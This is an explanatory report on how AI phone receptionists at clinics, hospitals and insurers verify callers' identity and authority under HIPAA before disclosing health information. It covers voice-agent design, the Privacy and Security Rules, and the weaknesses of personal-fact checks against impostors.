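# How AI Phone Receptionists Verify Callers Before Disclosing Health Information

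## What happens when an AI receptionist answers a patient's call

An AI receptionist is software that answers telephone calls and can look up or change records through connected systems. Clinics, hospitals and health insurers use it for calls that once went to a front desk or call centre, such as requests to book an appointment, refill a prescription or regain access to an online account. Many of these calls involve protected health information (PHI), which is identifiable health, treatment or payment information held by an organisation subject to HIPAA, the main US health privacy law. Anyone can call a clinic and give someone else's name, so the software must establish who is calling and what that person may hear before it reads out a test result. It has to do this with callers who may be ill, elderly or in a hurry.

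### Where AI receptionists work in 2026

Most published figures come from vendors or their customers, and they measure different things. *Health care's emerging risk* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports the closest to a sector-wide figure, from a survey of 250 health security and AI officials for Imprivata, a digital security company. It found that 28% of health organisations had AI agents in production and another 44% were piloting or testing them. These figures cover all AI agents, including those that don't handle phone calls, so the share with an AI receptionist is presumably lower. In the same survey, 72% said that AI tools or agents were going live without formal IT approval, which is worrying if one of those tools determines which questions callers must answer before it opens a record.

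Tampa General, in Florida, was losing about 40,000 calls a month before it installed a voice agent that now answers every incoming call, according to *Tampa General’s Arnold Says Voice Agent Hitting Right Notes* (2026), from the trade site healthsystemCIO.com. According to the hospital's figures in Fierce Healthcare's *How Tampa General Hospital and startup Hyro rolled out AI voice agents*, the share of calls that callers abandoned fell from 34% to 14.9% within two weeks of the launch, and the average wait fell from 6.2 minutes to 2.4. The agent had answered almost half a million calls by the time of that article. On 3 December, Hughes (2026) reported in *Duke Cancer Institute to roll out AI agent to nurse triage line* that Duke is extending a voice agent to all eight of its North Carolina cancer sites. In the pilot, the share of calls going straight to triage nurses fell by nearly two-thirds.

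Some hospitals now let an AI agent check callers' identities. Temple Health in Philadelphia says that Amazon Connect Health, a phone agent from Amazon Web Services (AWS), has verified patients on thousands of calls a week since June (Kayser, 2026, *Amazon is giving its patient-facing AI agents more to do*, Newsweek). AWS, which sells the agent, told Kayser that it cut about a minute from calls averaging four minutes at UC San Diego Health and freed 630 staff hours a week from verification. Those figures imply roughly 38,000 calls a week and suggest that identity checks had taken up about a quarter of the average call.

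AI receptionists do mostly administrative work. AWS's *Amazon Connect Health* page lists appointments, refills, portal password resets and general questions, with requests for controlled drugs going to a pharmacist. Sutter Health (2025), a Californian health system, adds billing enquiries. CXM's *Hyro Deploys Bilingual Voice AI at Tanner Health* describes an agent named Clara that is first to answer Tanner's callers, in English or Spanish. *A health insurance agency’s journey from pilot to full-time voice AI agent* (Vartabedian, 2026) describes an agent that prescreens people who ring the agency eHealth and are on Medicare, the US public insurance scheme mainly for older people.

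AI agents also make calls. UC San Diego Health's *First of its kind AI voice tool redefines GI procedure prep* describes an agent that calls patients before a colonoscopy with instructions drawn from their records. *Perfecting Human-AI Interaction at Clinical Scale* (Mukherjee, Sanz Ausin and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the vendor Hippocratic AI, reports that the company's agents already communicate diagnostic results by voice.

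Hippocratic AI reports more than 10 million real patient calls. Vocca, which sells phone agents to medical practices, claims over a million calls a month across 15,000 practitioners (Pennic, 2026: *Vocca Raises $20M for Specialty-Specific AI Phone Agents*). Neither company's total shows how often the agent opened a patient's record. BCG, a consultancy that advises on such projects, estimates in *Transforming Patient Access Centers with AI* that 40% to 50% of calls will still need a human in the near term.

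### The path of a single call

Suppose a patient rings her clinic and asks, "What did my blood test show?" The clinic's phone system passes the call to the software, by ordinary call forwarding or through SIP, a standard protocol for setting up calls over the internet. From there the usual design is a chain of three programs, which engineers call a cascade. One turns speech into text, a large language model works out what to do and say, and another turns the reply into synthetic speech. Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Building Enterprise Realtime Voice Agents from Scratch*, a tutorial from the software company Salesforce, built theirs as a hospital receptionist, which makes the steps easy to follow:

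1. The caller's audio arrives in slices of 20 milliseconds. A small program separates speech from silence, and 700 milliseconds of silence counts as the end of the caller's turn.
2. The speech recogniser produces provisional transcripts while the caller talks and a final one when she stops. Only the final text goes to the language model.
3. The model receives the conversation so far and a description of five tools: checking availability, making an appointment, cancelling one, and fetching information about a doctor or a patient. It outputs either words to speak or a structured request to run a tool. Here it requests the patient's information.
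4. Ordinary program code runs the lookup and adds the result to the conversation. The model then runs again, and the loop repeats until it outputs words.
5. A buffer gathers those words into sentences and sends each finished sentence to the speech synthesiser while the model is still producing the next.

In the test, the first sound came after about 755 milliseconds. This includes the time to generate the first word, complete a sentence and convert it to speech, but not the additional time for speech recognition.

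The lookup matters most for privacy, because once the blood test is part of the conversation, the model can repeat any of it to whoever is on the line. Designers can put an access gate at the lookup, which is ordinary program code that withholds records from the language model until the required checks have passed. Because the system speaks sentence by sentence, the caller may hear the first sentence before the model has generated the second. A filter that inspects the whole answer before releasing it therefore brings back the awkward pause.

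A speech-to-speech system replaces most of the chain with one model that takes in audio and puts out audio. According to *VAmoS Bench* (Meyer, Shayegan and colleagues, 2026), a voice-agent test from the simulation company Veris AI, the parts of a cascade are often easier to control or swap, while speech-to-speech can respond faster and keeps information in the sound of a voice that a transcript loses. *From Text to Voice* (2026) notes that some of these models request a lookup without producing an intermediate transcript. Unless someone adds a separate transcriber, a clinic's other software then has no text of the caller's words to inspect before the lookup. In March, Qiu and colleagues still described the cascade as the design of all production voice agents. By July, Meyer and colleagues had tested eleven agents, four of them speech-to-speech, so clinics can no longer assume there will be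 a transcript.

The software can mishear callers, whichever design a clinic buys. Mukherjee and colleagues argue that many apparent reasoning errors are really input errors, such as a swapped digit or a background voice mistaken for the patient's. They report error rates on medical speech of 12.8% for OpenAI's GPT-4o and 7.3% for their own system. These figures come from a vendor evaluating its own product, but even the lower error rate can cause problems when the misheard word is a surname or a date of birth.

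### Which record, which caller, which right

Answering "What did my blood test show?" requires three separate checks, and any one can fail even if the other two succeed. Identification finds the patient record the call is about. Identity verification establishes that the caller is who they claim to be. The authority check establishes that the caller has a right to receive the particular information requested.

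Suppose a clinic has two patients called Anna Reed. One calls for her own result and proves who she is, but the software opens the other Anna's record and reads out that patient's cholesterol. This is a failure of identification. In a second call, a former flatmate who remembers Anna's birthday pretends to be her, and the software opens the correct record and reads out the result. Only identity verification has failed, because the real Anna would be entitled to the answer. Then Anna's husband Tom calls, proves who he is, and asks about her results, which she has told the clinic not to share with him. If the software answers, it fails on authority, even though it has identified both the record and the caller correctly.

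Identity and authority are easy to confuse because the most common call is from a patient asking about herself, and confirming who she is usually establishes that she may have the information. Identification and identity verification are easy to confuse because the same facts often serve both. If the software uses a name and date of birth to find a record and then accepts them as proof of identity, anyone who knows those two facts can pass the check. The bank agent in Meyer and colleagues' test separates the two steps. The caller gives the last four digits of a card, which locates the account, and must then supply a name and either the address or the phone number on file. The agent may not read anything back until those details match.

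A product's label may not show which of these questions the product addresses. AWS's *Amazon Connect Health FAQs* say that patient verification comes before access to health information and that each health system chooses the details the agent asks for. An earlier AWS post, *Announcing agentic AI for healthcare patient engagement in Amazon Connect (Preview)*, describes verification for caregivers as well as patients. Matching details in the patient's record cannot be enough to verify a caregiver, because the record describes someone else.

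### Who is on the line

Patients are only some of the callers, and the hard question changes from one caller to the next:

- Patients asking about themselves. The difficulty is proving identity.
- Parents. The law treats most parents of minors as personal representatives, people who stand in the patient's place for access to records. The software still has to establish that this adult is this child's parent.
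- Spouses, who may know every detail on file and still have no right to the answer.
- Adult children looking after an elderly parent, some with paperwork at the clinic and some with only the parent's voice in the background.
- Other clinics and pharmacies. They often need an answer quickly for treatment, and the employee who rings may be a stranger to the clinic.
- Insurers asking about a claim. An insurer that runs its own AI receptionist faces the reverse problem, a caller who claims to speak for a doctor's office.
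- Police officers, whose authority depends on more than a badge number read over the phone.
- Patients' own AI assistants.

HIPAA sets different conditions for these groups, so a "verified" status in the software must also specify who the caller was verified as and for what purpose.

AI assistants are a new kind of caller. Nabile Safdar, chief AI officer at Emory Healthcare, thinks health systems must either block these agents or build their own (Bruce, 2026, *Patients’ AI agents are coming for appointment scheduling*). A legitimate assistant calls in a synthetic voice on behalf of a patient who may not be on the line, so the clinic has to verify the patient's identity and confirm that she asked the assistant to make the request. Once legitimate callers use synthetic voices, such a voice is also no longer a reliable sign of fraud.

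### Letting in the impostor, turning away the patient

An identity check can fail by accepting an impostor (false acceptance) or by turning away a genuine caller (false rejection). A false acceptance mainly harms the patient, who is not on the call and may never learn of it. AWS says that patients using Amazon Connect Health verify once and can then complete several tasks. This is convenient for patients, but it also means that an impostor who passes the check once could complete several tasks.

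False rejection harms the caller, who may be trying to get a test result or a refill. If staff are available, she may only have to wait a few minutes in a queue, but at night she may not get an answer at all. The nearest evidence comes from general practices in South Yorkshire, England, where an AI agent called Emma had trouble understanding local accents. Landymore's *Patients Are Skipping Going to the Doctor* (2026) describes one patient who told the watchdog Healthwatch Rotherham about hanging up without trying to book. These complaints concern speech recognition rather than verification, and there are too few to show how often this happens. Still, a caller faces the same problem if the software can't understand her date of birth. Rock Health's *Will agentic AI expand access—or widen gaps?* notes that the phone remains an important way to reach care for many people with low literacy and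 many on Medicaid, the public insurance for people on low incomes, who may have no easy alternative when the phone fails.

Making a given check stricter usually means that it rejects more genuine callers and accepts fewer impostors. Suppose a clinic gets 10,000 calls in a week, ten of them from impostors. A check that wrongly rejects 2% of genuine callers and accepts 10% of impostors would turn away about 200 genuine callers and let only one impostor through. The clinic will hear from some of the genuine callers it turned away, but it probably won't hear from the impostor.

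The usual performance figures also favour completing a call over transferring it to staff. Call centres measure containment, the share of calls that the automated system resolves without passing them to a human. Notable's *Eliminating patient hold times* (2026), a vendor's account, gives a containment rate of 64% for the help desk of Catholic Health's patient portal. A call in which an impostor obtained a patient's information and hung up would count as a success, while a careful transfer to staff would lower the rate. Meyer and colleagues point out that on some calls the correct outcome is a refusal.

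### What changes when software replaces the receptionist

Software follows the same instructions on every call. It doesn't skip the date of birth because the waiting room is full, or because the caller is charming or in tears. That protects patients from pretexts (invented identities or stories used to obtain information) that work by wearing down a tired clerk. It also means that a story that gets past the agent once has a good chance of working again, both at the same clinic and at others with the same product and settings. However, an agent that refuses a caller once may not refuse the same words on another call. When Meyer and colleagues ran the same 100 simulated calls three times through each agent, completion rates shifted between runs, with standard errors of up to 5.5 percentage points.

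An AI receptionist doesn't get impatient, which helps callers who are hard of hearing or have to look for their insurance card. But unless its designers have set a limit, it will also let a caller keep guessing a date of birth, whereas a human receptionist would become suspicious by the fifth wrong answer.

Clinics that use Emma say it lets them take more calls at once, with no waiting on the phone, and Tampa General's shorter waits show why this is appealing. But the extra capacity also helps someone trying to guess a patient's details, who can place twenty calls in the time a busy front desk would have taken to answer one. A limit on failed attempts that resets with each call won't stop them, so the system has to keep the count in the patient's record and carry it over from call to call.

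The clearest loss when an AI receptionist replaces a human one is personal acquaintance with patients. A receptionist in a small practice may recognise a patient's voice and know that her son no longer speaks to her. An AI receptionist has only what is in the record, which seldom mentions family quarrels. Acquaintance was never a dependable check, since a receptionist can mistake a voice or be too curious about a neighbour, but it caught things that no list of questions covers.

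Passing difficult calls to staff restores some of that judgement, provided staff know what the software established. AWS describes a handoff in which the employee receives a summary of the call that includes the caller's verification status. The patient then doesn't have to repeat herself, but an impostor who has fooled the software also reaches the employee already marked as verified.

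## What HIPAA requires before information is given out by phone

HIPAA requires a clinic to verify an unknown caller before disclosing protected health information (PHI), but lets the clinic choose the method. This requirement is in the Privacy Rule, the HIPAA regulations on who may receive health information, at 45 CFR 164.514(h). It applies to covered entities, which are the health providers, health plans and claims clearinghouses that HIPAA regulates directly, whether a person or a computer answers the phone. Other parts of the Privacy Rule let clinics talk to relatives without proof of who they are and limit how difficult clinics can make it for patients to get their own records.

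### The verification rule, clause by clause

Section 164.514(h) requires the clinic to verify the identity of the person asking, and that person's authority to receive the information, before any disclosure that the Privacy Rule permits. A caller who proves that she works for an insurer has established her identity but not her authority, because the insurer may have no dealings with the patient.

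The clinic can skip either check if it already knows the answer. This makes sense for a receptionist who has greeted the same patient for ten years, but it is harder to apply to software. Matching a caller's number to one on file only identifies the phone line, which other people in the household may use. It is safer for an AI receptionist to treat every caller as unknown.

Under a second clause, if another part of the Privacy Rule makes a document or statement a condition of disclosure, the clinic must obtain it first. For example, an employer who wants an employee's test results generally needs the patient's signed authorisation, so an AI receptionist can't accept the employer's word that the patient agreed. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which writes and enforces the HIPAA rules, says in an official answer on electronic records exchange that verification can be oral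 or written in most cases. Written documentation is required only when a document is a condition of the disclosure, and it can be a scanned form or carry a valid electronic signature. HHS adds that the Privacy Rule generally has no "specific or technical verification requirements".

Under the remaining clauses, a clinic may rely on a document that looks valid on its face if doing so is reasonable in the circumstances. It may also rely on a public official's badge or similar credential when the request is made in person, and on government letterhead when the request is made in writing. The clauses list no proof of identity for officials who call by phone. A caller who says he is a detective and reads out a badge number has supplied neither form of proof, so an AI receptionist should pass him to staff, who can ask for the request in writing.

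When patients ask for their own records, HHS's guidance on the right of access calls for "reasonable steps" to verify their identity. It doesn't require any particular proof, such as a copy of a driving licence. Oral verification is acceptable, and the method may depend on whether the patient asks in person, by phone or online.

Whether a clinic took "reasonable steps" depends on its conduct rather than the result. An impostor getting past a sensible check doesn't by itself prove that the clinic broke section 164.514(h), although separate rules on breaches may still require the clinic to notify the patient. A clinic that asks no questions can break the rule even if every caller is genuine. What counts as reasonable can also change, so a question that was adequate at a staffed front desk may not be adequate on an automated line.

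### Relatives and friends need not prove who they are

The identity requirement does not apply to disclosures under section 164.510, which covers conversations with relatives, friends and other people involved in a patient's care. HHS says in number 534 of its frequently asked questions (FAQs) that HIPAA does not require a provider to obtain proof of identity when one of these people calls about the patient's condition. The caller only has to state that he or she is a family member or friend, or is involved in the patient's care or payment for it. Providers may set stricter rules. If the caller is not a relative or friend, the provider must be reasonably sure that the patient asked that person to be involved.

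HIPAA therefore requires more proof from a woman asking about her own blood test than from a man who says he is her husband. The exception is easier to understand on a hospital ward, where a nurse who has just spoken to the patient takes a call from the patient's sister. HHS wrote the answer in 2008 and last reviewed it in 2013, when someone like that nurse usually answered the phone.

The exception removes the need for proof of identity, but it doesn't entitle the caller to an answer. Section 164.510(b) still sets conditions:

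- If the patient is available and able to make decisions, the clinic needs her agreement, or must give her a chance to object and hear no objection. It may also infer from the circumstances, using professional judgment, that she doesn't object.
- If she is absent, or can't decide because of incapacity or an emergency, the clinic must use professional judgment to determine whether the disclosure is in her best interests.
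- In either case, the clinic may share only what is directly relevant to the caller's involvement in her care or in paying for it.

A receptionist could tell a son who drives his mother to dialysis when to arrive and whether she should eat beforehand, but could not disclose her psychiatric diagnosis from twenty years ago. Anna Reed's husband, from the earlier example, does not meet the first condition because she has already objected.

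The exception depends on the kind of disclosure, not on the family relationship. A husband's claim that he is involved in his wife's care is not enough to get a complete copy of her record. If a daughter requests her father's records under a power of attorney, she is claiming his legal rights, and the clinic has to verify who she is and what the document allows. An AI receptionist misapplies the rule if it marks callers as "family, no ID needed" and then opens the whole record.

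Even a clinic that reads HIPAA correctly can give a patient's information to an impostor. Suppose Anna has agreed that the clinic may discuss her treatment with her sister. Anyone who knows that Anna has a sister can call and claim to be that sister, and HIPAA doesn't require the clinic to check. FAQ 534 allows clinics to be stricter, and those with automated lines should be.

Section 164.510 also covers hospital directories. A hospital may tell a caller who asks for a patient by name where she is in the building and what her general condition is, such as "stable", unless she has objected. An AI agent on a hospital switchboard can do this without verifying the caller, provided it first checks whether the patient has objected.

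### Can software exercise professional judgment?

Some disclosures to relatives need little or no judgment. If a patient has given the clinic permission to discuss her appointments with her son, the software can look that up. If she is on the line herself, the software can ask her whether it may share the information with him. It must first verify that the speaker is the patient, because her agreement counts only if she gives it herself.

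It is harder for software to infer that an absent patient wouldn't mind, or to decide what is best for someone who is unconscious. There is still a case for letting it make these judgments, because the Privacy Rule places the duty on the covered entity, not on a particular employee, and organisations routinely exercise judgment by writing policies in advance. The rule also lets a clinic rely on common practice when letting someone collect a patient's filled prescription or X-rays. A pharmacy could plausibly set a policy that its AI receptionist may tell any caller who has the order number that the order is ready.

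However, the best-interests test concerns a particular patient on a particular occasion, and the word "professional" suggests a trained person who is accountable for the decision. A language model can produce equally plausible reasons for disclosing and for refusing, and it may not make the same choice on every call. On the more cautious reading, software may apply a permission the patient has given or a narrow policy that professionals have approved, and should send all other requests to staff.

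HHS may have changed this standard. According to HHS's *HIPAA Privacy Rule and Care Coordination*, a January 2021 proposal would have replaced "professional judgment" in section 164.510(b) with a good-faith belief that the disclosure is in the patient's best interests. That proposal led to the amendments published in November 2026. *HIPAA 15-Day Access Rule*, from the compliance directory HIPAA Path, lists several proposals that HHS dropped from the final version, and this isn't among them. That is only weak evidence that HHS adopted the change, so a clinic should check section 164.510(b) as published in the Federal Register before relying on the looser standard. Even under that standard, it would still be unclear how a program could hold a good-faith belief, just as it is unclear how one could exercise professional judgment.

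### The duty not to obstruct patients

Patients have a legal right to see and get copies of most of their records, and a clinic can violate that right by making its identity checks too strict. HHS has long warned in its access guidance that verification must not create a barrier to access or unreasonably delay it. If a patient wants a copy mailed to her home, for example, her doctor may not require her to come to the office with proof of identity.

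The November 2026 amendments reportedly make this warning a binding rule. According to the investment newsletter *HHS Just Halved the Wait for Your Medical Records* (Gayed, 2026), covered entities may not impose a verification measure that impedes access when a less burdensome one is practicable. HIPAA Path describes a softer rule, under which clinics may not impose unreasonable measures but don't always have to choose the least burdensome one.

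These accounts would lead to different decisions. Suppose a clinic could verify patients with either a birth date or a short-lived one-time code sent to a phone or account already on file. Giving a birth date is less trouble, so a strict reading of Gayed's version might forbid the code. That would be odd, because the clinic would have to use its weakest workable check. HIPAA Path's version would allow the code if the extra effort adds real protection. The 2021 proposal supports this reading, since it was aimed at unreasonable measures that caused patients unnecessary effort or expense. HIPAA Path's version is more plausible, but the clinic's lawyers should confirm it against the published wording.

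The rule takes effect on 19 January 2027, according to *Department of Health and Human Services*, a review by GAO, Congress's audit agency. Gayed reports that covered entities have until 19 July 2027 to comply. The change that has received most attention cuts the deadline for answering access requests from 30 days to 15. Clinics can still take one 30-day extension (Pennic, 2026, *HHS Issues Final HIPAA Privacy Rule*). Paula Stannard, who directs HHS's Office for Civil Rights, is "convinced" that the rule will improve data sharing and care coordination (Hughes, 2026, *Updated HIPAA privacy law sets rules for sharing health data with apps*).

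The shorter deadline also affects phone agents. HIPAA Path notes that the 15 days keep running while a clinic clarifies a request, and that a clinic can't accept requests only through its patient portal. An AI receptionist may therefore put the clinic in breach if it tells every caller to "use the portal", or if it takes a request, fails to verify the caller and leaves the request in a queue that nobody reads.

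A patient who calls about her blood test may just want to know the result, without making a formal access request. The clinic may tell her under HIPAA's general permission to share information with patients. HIPAA also lets clinics require access requests to be in writing, as long as they tell patients so. The duty not to obstruct access matters most when callers ask for copies or need to get back into an online account. The amendments make portal access free, but that doesn't help a patient who has forgotten her password and can't pass the phone agent's check.

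Clinics have reason to take this duty seriously. In 2019 the Office for Civil Rights began an initiative on patients' access to their records, which had led to more than 50 announced enforcement actions by spring 2025. A clinic that makes every check as strict as possible to keep out impostors could face enforcement too.

### Three policies under both duties

Suppose a patient calls three clinics to ask for a copy of her test results, and each has a different policy.

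The first clinic asks only for her name and date of birth. This doesn't obstruct her, but relatives, former partners and anyone with her leaked personal data could pass too. Section 164.514(h) doesn't ban this check, and a clinic could argue that it is reasonable for something minor. It is much harder to defend for test results, particularly if the software doesn't limit wrong guesses. HIPAA also requires the clinic to analyse the risks to its electronic records, and an honest analysis would include this one.

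The second clinic sends a one-time code to the phone number on file. If the patient has changed her number or has no mobile phone, she can ask staff to verify her another way on the same day. This policy does best under both duties. The code only proves that the caller controls the phone, so a spouse who picks it up could pass the check, but it is clearly a reasonable step. The alternative matters as much as the code, because without it patients who can't receive codes couldn't get their records by phone. It also needs to be about as strong as the code, or an impostor could avoid the code by saying she has lost her phone.

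The third clinic posts the patient a form to sign in front of a notary, who checks the signer's identity. This would be difficult for an impostor, but also for a patient who is housebound or can't take time off work. HIPAA Path advises clinics that demand notarised forms or visits in person to revise their process. The notary requirement was already hard to reconcile with HHS's earlier guidance, since the clinic could verify most patients remotely. Asking a relative for a copy of an existing power of attorney is different, because that document gives the relative authority to act for the patient.

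### People who stand in the patient's place

HIPAA requires clinics to treat a patient's personal representative as the patient for most purposes. An adult's personal representative is someone with legal authority to make health care decisions for them, such as a court-appointed guardian or the holder of a health care power of attorney. The representative has this status only for matters within that authority. For example, someone authorized to make decisions only about life support isn't entitled to information about the patient's skin condition.

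A daughter may therefore be calling as a relative or as her father's legal representative, depending on what she requests. If she asks what time to collect him, the clinic can treat her as someone involved in his care, but it needs to see the legal document before giving her his full record. An AI receptionist is poorly suited to interpreting a power of attorney during a call. Staff can read it once and record the representative's name and the limits of her authority, so the software only has to verify on later calls that the caller is that person and the request is within those limits.

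Parents are usually the personal representatives of their minor children, but a parent may not have that status for care if the child lawfully consented to it alone, a court approved it, or the parent agreed that the doctor and child could keep it confidential. State law often determines when a minor can consent and what a parent may see. For example, a mother may be entitled to hear about her 15-year-old son's broken wrist but not about his test for a sexually transmitted infection. Software that gives parents full access until a child turns 18 will sometimes be wrong, so it has to restrict access by individual test or visit.

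A clinic may also refuse to treat someone as a patient's representative if it reasonably believes that the person has abused or neglected the patient, or could endanger her, and decides in its professional judgment that recognising the person isn't in her best interests. An AI receptionist can act on that decision only if staff have put a warning in the record that the software can read.

### How much the caller may hear

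Once a clinic has decided that it may talk to a caller, it must consider how much to disclose. The Privacy Rule's minimum necessary standard requires reasonable efforts to limit PHI to what the purpose calls for. It doesn't apply when a clinic gives patients their own information, or when it shares information with another provider for treatment. The usual position for each type of caller is as follows:

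| Caller | Does HIPAA require verification? | How much may the clinic disclose? |
|---|---|---|
| Patient | Yes, unless the clinic already knows her | Her own information, with no minimum necessary limit |
| Personal representative | Yes, including legal authority | The same as the patient, within the scope of that authority |
| Relative or friend involved in care | No proof of identity, but the conditions on agreement and judgment apply | Only what is directly relevant to that involvement |
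| Another provider, for treatment | Yes | What the treatment calls for, with no minimum necessary limit |
| Insurer, for payment | Yes | The minimum necessary for the payment question |
| Police officer | Yes, including legal authority | Only what the particular legal permission covers |

The standard limits how the clinic uses PHI as well as what callers hear, so it also covers the information the software retrieves. If a patient wants to move an appointment, the AI receptionist needs her bookings and perhaps her doctor's name. A lookup that loads her whole chart into the language model is hard to justify, even if the caller never hears the rest.

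A patient's AI assistant doesn't fit neatly into the table. HIPAA's definition of a person covers human beings and organisations, so the software itself isn't a recipient. The clinic is disclosing either to the patient, who is using the assistant as a tool, or to the company that runs it. The November amendments define a "personal health application", which Pennic describes as a consumer-directed app that covered entities and their contractors don't manage. Some assistants may meet that definition, but the new provisions on apps concern electronic copies of records, and it would be a stretch to apply them to an assistant's questions by phone. HIPAA Path notes that even for those copies, the rule doesn't specifically confirm that a clinic may contact the patient to check that she asked for the transfer. Until HHS clarifies this, the cautious approach is to verify the patient directly and record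 what she has allowed the clinic to tell the assistant.

### Where patients want to be reached

Under section 164.522(b), patients can ask a provider to contact them in a particular way, such as on a work number instead of a shared home phone. The provider must accommodate any reasonable request and may not ask for the reason. A health plan must accommodate a reasonable request only if the patient clearly states that disclosure could endanger her.

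This right affects verification as well as messages. An AI receptionist that verifies a caller by sending a one-time code to the home number, or by calling that number back, might alert the person from whom the patient is hiding her treatment. Even a message like "this is the fertility clinic, please call us" can reveal a great deal. The software has to check the patient's contact instructions before choosing where to send a code, and it shouldn't let an unverified caller change them.

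In one case on HHS's published list of resolved complaints, a hospital employee left a phone message with a patient's daughter that described the patient's condition and treatment plan. The employee had called the patient's home number, although the patient had asked the hospital to use her work number. The Office for Civil Rights found problems with how the hospital handled both the minimum necessary standard and confidential communications. The hospital adopted new procedures and trained staff on what they could leave in a message and how to check patients' contact instructions.

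In the other case, a patient complained that a hospital had left PHI on her home answering machine after she asked it to use only her mobile or work phone. The hospital retrained a whole department and revised its policy. HHS's summaries of both cases describe corrective steps and mention no fine. In both cases, the hospital already had the instructions at issue, and no impostor was involved. An AI agent could repeat the error on thousands of calls if it isn't connected to the field where staff record those instructions.

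### The vendor's duties

A company that supplies an AI receptionist and handles PHI for a clinic is a business associate, a contractor with its own duties under HIPAA. The clinic needs a written contract that requires the vendor to protect the information and limits what it may do with it. If the clinic delegates one of its Privacy Rule duties, such as verifying callers, the contract must require the vendor to meet the standard that applies to the clinic.

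Under HHS's *Modifications to the HIPAA Privacy, Security, Enforcement, and Breach Notification Rules* (2013), which implemented changes from the 2009 HITECH Act, business associates are directly liable for violating the Security Rule, HIPAA's regulations on protecting electronic records, and for using or disclosing PHI in ways their contracts don't allow. Subcontractors that handle PHI are also business associates. In the cascade design, these can include separate companies for speech recognition, the language model and speech synthesis. A phone company that merely carries the call generally isn't a business associate.

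A vendor's contract doesn't relieve the clinic of responsibility. If a product lets the clinic choose what the agent asks, as AWS's does, keeping a weak default is still a choice about verification, and the clinic should be able to explain why it is reasonable. A tool put into use without formal IT approval may also lack the required contract. Clinics with existing contracts will get some extra time to update them for the November amendments, according to Pennic.

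Some callers who are deaf or hard of hearing use a telecommunications relay service, in which an assistant speaks to the clinic for them. Gayed reports that under the amendments, relay providers no longer count as business associates and the rule expressly permits disclosures to relay assistants. An AI receptionist shouldn't reject a relay call because the speaker isn't the patient, but it still has to verify the patient using the answers the assistant passes on.

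### What the Security Rule adds

The Security Rule's own authentication standard, section 164.312(d), requires covered entities and business associates to have procedures to verify that anyone seeking access to electronic PHI "is the one claimed". The Security Rule doesn't cover an ordinary phone conversation between two people. Under HHS guidance, however, it does cover telephone voice response systems, because people can use them to put information into a computer system and get information out. An AI receptionist that reads from an electronic record looks much more like one of those systems than like a conversation between two people. A clinic should therefore assume that the authentication standard applies to its callers as well as to employees who log in to the software. The standard doesn't specify a verification method either.

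HIPAA does not require two identifiers from every caller, though a vendor may tell a clinic that it does. The idea may come from hospital accreditation, where the Joint Commission has long required staff to use at least two patient identifiers before steps such as giving a drug or taking a blood sample. That requirement is meant to prevent staff from treating the wrong patient, so it concerns identification, not identity verification.

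HIPAA doesn't currently require multi-factor authentication of callers either, which combines different kinds of proof, such as a password and a code sent to a phone. HHS proposed new multi-factor requirements in January 2025 as part of an overhaul of the Security Rule, but the overhaul isn't in force. *Final action on HIPAA Security Rule modifications now projected for July 2027* (Higgins and Hafkey, 2026) reports that the government had previously projected final action for May 2026. The proposal would also require clinics to run annual penetration tests, in which testers try to break into a system, and to get written verification at least once a year that their business associates have certain technical safeguards.

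The final rule may be narrower. Davis Wright Tremaine's *HHS Updates HIPAA Rulemaking Timeframes* (2026) predicts that HHS will adopt only some of the proposals, probably the less controversial ones that it thinks would reduce risk the most. Even if HHS keeps the multi-factor requirement, the wording will determine whether it covers patients on the phone or only people who log in to a clinic's systems. For now, a clinic may choose a multi-factor check for sensitive requests because it offers better protection, but a vendor that calls it a current HIPAA requirement is wrong.

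## Questions about personal facts, and how impostors answer them

HIPAA lets clinics choose how to verify callers, and they usually ask for a few personal facts. The caller gives a name and birth date, then an address or the last four digits of a Social Security number. If the answers match the patient's record, the clinic treats the caller as the patient. This method, called a knowledge check, works only if nobody else knows the answers, but someone else nearly always knows these facts.

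Hospitals have used this check since the Privacy Rule took effect. In March 2003, a month before most providers had to comply, the University of Nebraska Medical Center told its employees how to handle unknown callers. *Caller ID*, a weekly staff message, suggested asking for the patient's address, Social Security number and birth date, or "other information that such a caller should know". If the caller represented an organisation, employees could ask for a fax on its letterhead. Call-centre software also supports this check. Salesforce's documentation page *Protect Personal Health Information* gives the Social Security number, birth date, insurance details and driving licence number as examples of what an agent might ask for.

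Questions about personal facts are popular because they take seconds, work on any phone without other equipment, and rely on answers the clinic already has on file.

### Facts that other people know

Parents, former partners, old flatmates and some colleagues know a patient's birth date. Anyone who lives with her knows her address, and a husband who files a joint tax return with her has seen her Social Security number. Strangers can find birthdays on social media and addresses in property records.

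Thieves have these facts about many people. UnitedHealth Group estimated that the 2024 attack on its subsidiary Change Healthcare, which processes medical claims, affected about 190 million people. The stolen data varied from person to person but could include birth dates, addresses, insurance numbers and Social Security numbers. A patient can't change her birth date the way she can change a stolen password, and the government issues new Social Security numbers only in unusual cases. Banks, pharmacies and schools rely on the same few facts, so a leak at any of them weakens the check at all the others.

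Impostors can also steal the answers from recordings and transcripts of calls with AI receptionists. Assort Health, which makes voice agents for medical practices, had security incidents in August and on 9 November, according to PYMNTS's *AI Voice Firm Assort Health Struck by 2 Security Incidents* (2026). Such incidents don't necessarily expose call data, but clinics have good reason to ask vendors how long they keep verification answers and whether they can delete them from stored calls.

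The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) no longer lists security questions as an acceptable way to log in. NIST's *Authenticators and Verifiers* explains that the answers are often "private but not secret" and that people reuse them on several sites. The answers are also harder to store safely than passwords. A website can keep passwords in a scrambled form that reveals nothing to a thief, because a password must match exactly. It often can't do this with personal answers, since a user may say "Central High" when the file has "Central High School".

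Phone agents have to accept even more variation in answers, because they also have to allow for accents, abbreviations and bad lines. Each variation they accept makes an impostor's guess more likely to pass.

### How often guesses succeed

Most measurements of knowledge checks come from websites, which used to ask security questions when users forgot their passwords. *It’s no secret* (Schechter, Brush and Egelman, 2009) tested the questions that AOL, Google, Microsoft and Yahoo used at the time. Participants answered the questions, and then their acquaintances tried to guess the answers. Acquaintances whom the participants would not have trusted with their webmail passwords guessed 17% of the answers. According to Memex's blog post about the study, *Are Your “Secret Questions” Too Easily Answered?*, 130 people took part, and acquaintances they did trust guessed 28%.

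The 17% figure probably underestimates how often an impostor could answer a clinic's questions, since an ex-husband knows his former wife's birthday even if he has to guess the name of her favourite teacher.

Strangers could also guess some of the answers. Someone who tried the most popular answers among the other participants would have got 13% of the answers right within five attempts. Schechter and colleagues warn that this is partly because their participants lived in the same area, so the result may not apply to websites with users all over the world. But a local clinic's patients also live in the same area. If the clinic asks for a city of birth, the name of the nearest town with a maternity ward will often be right.

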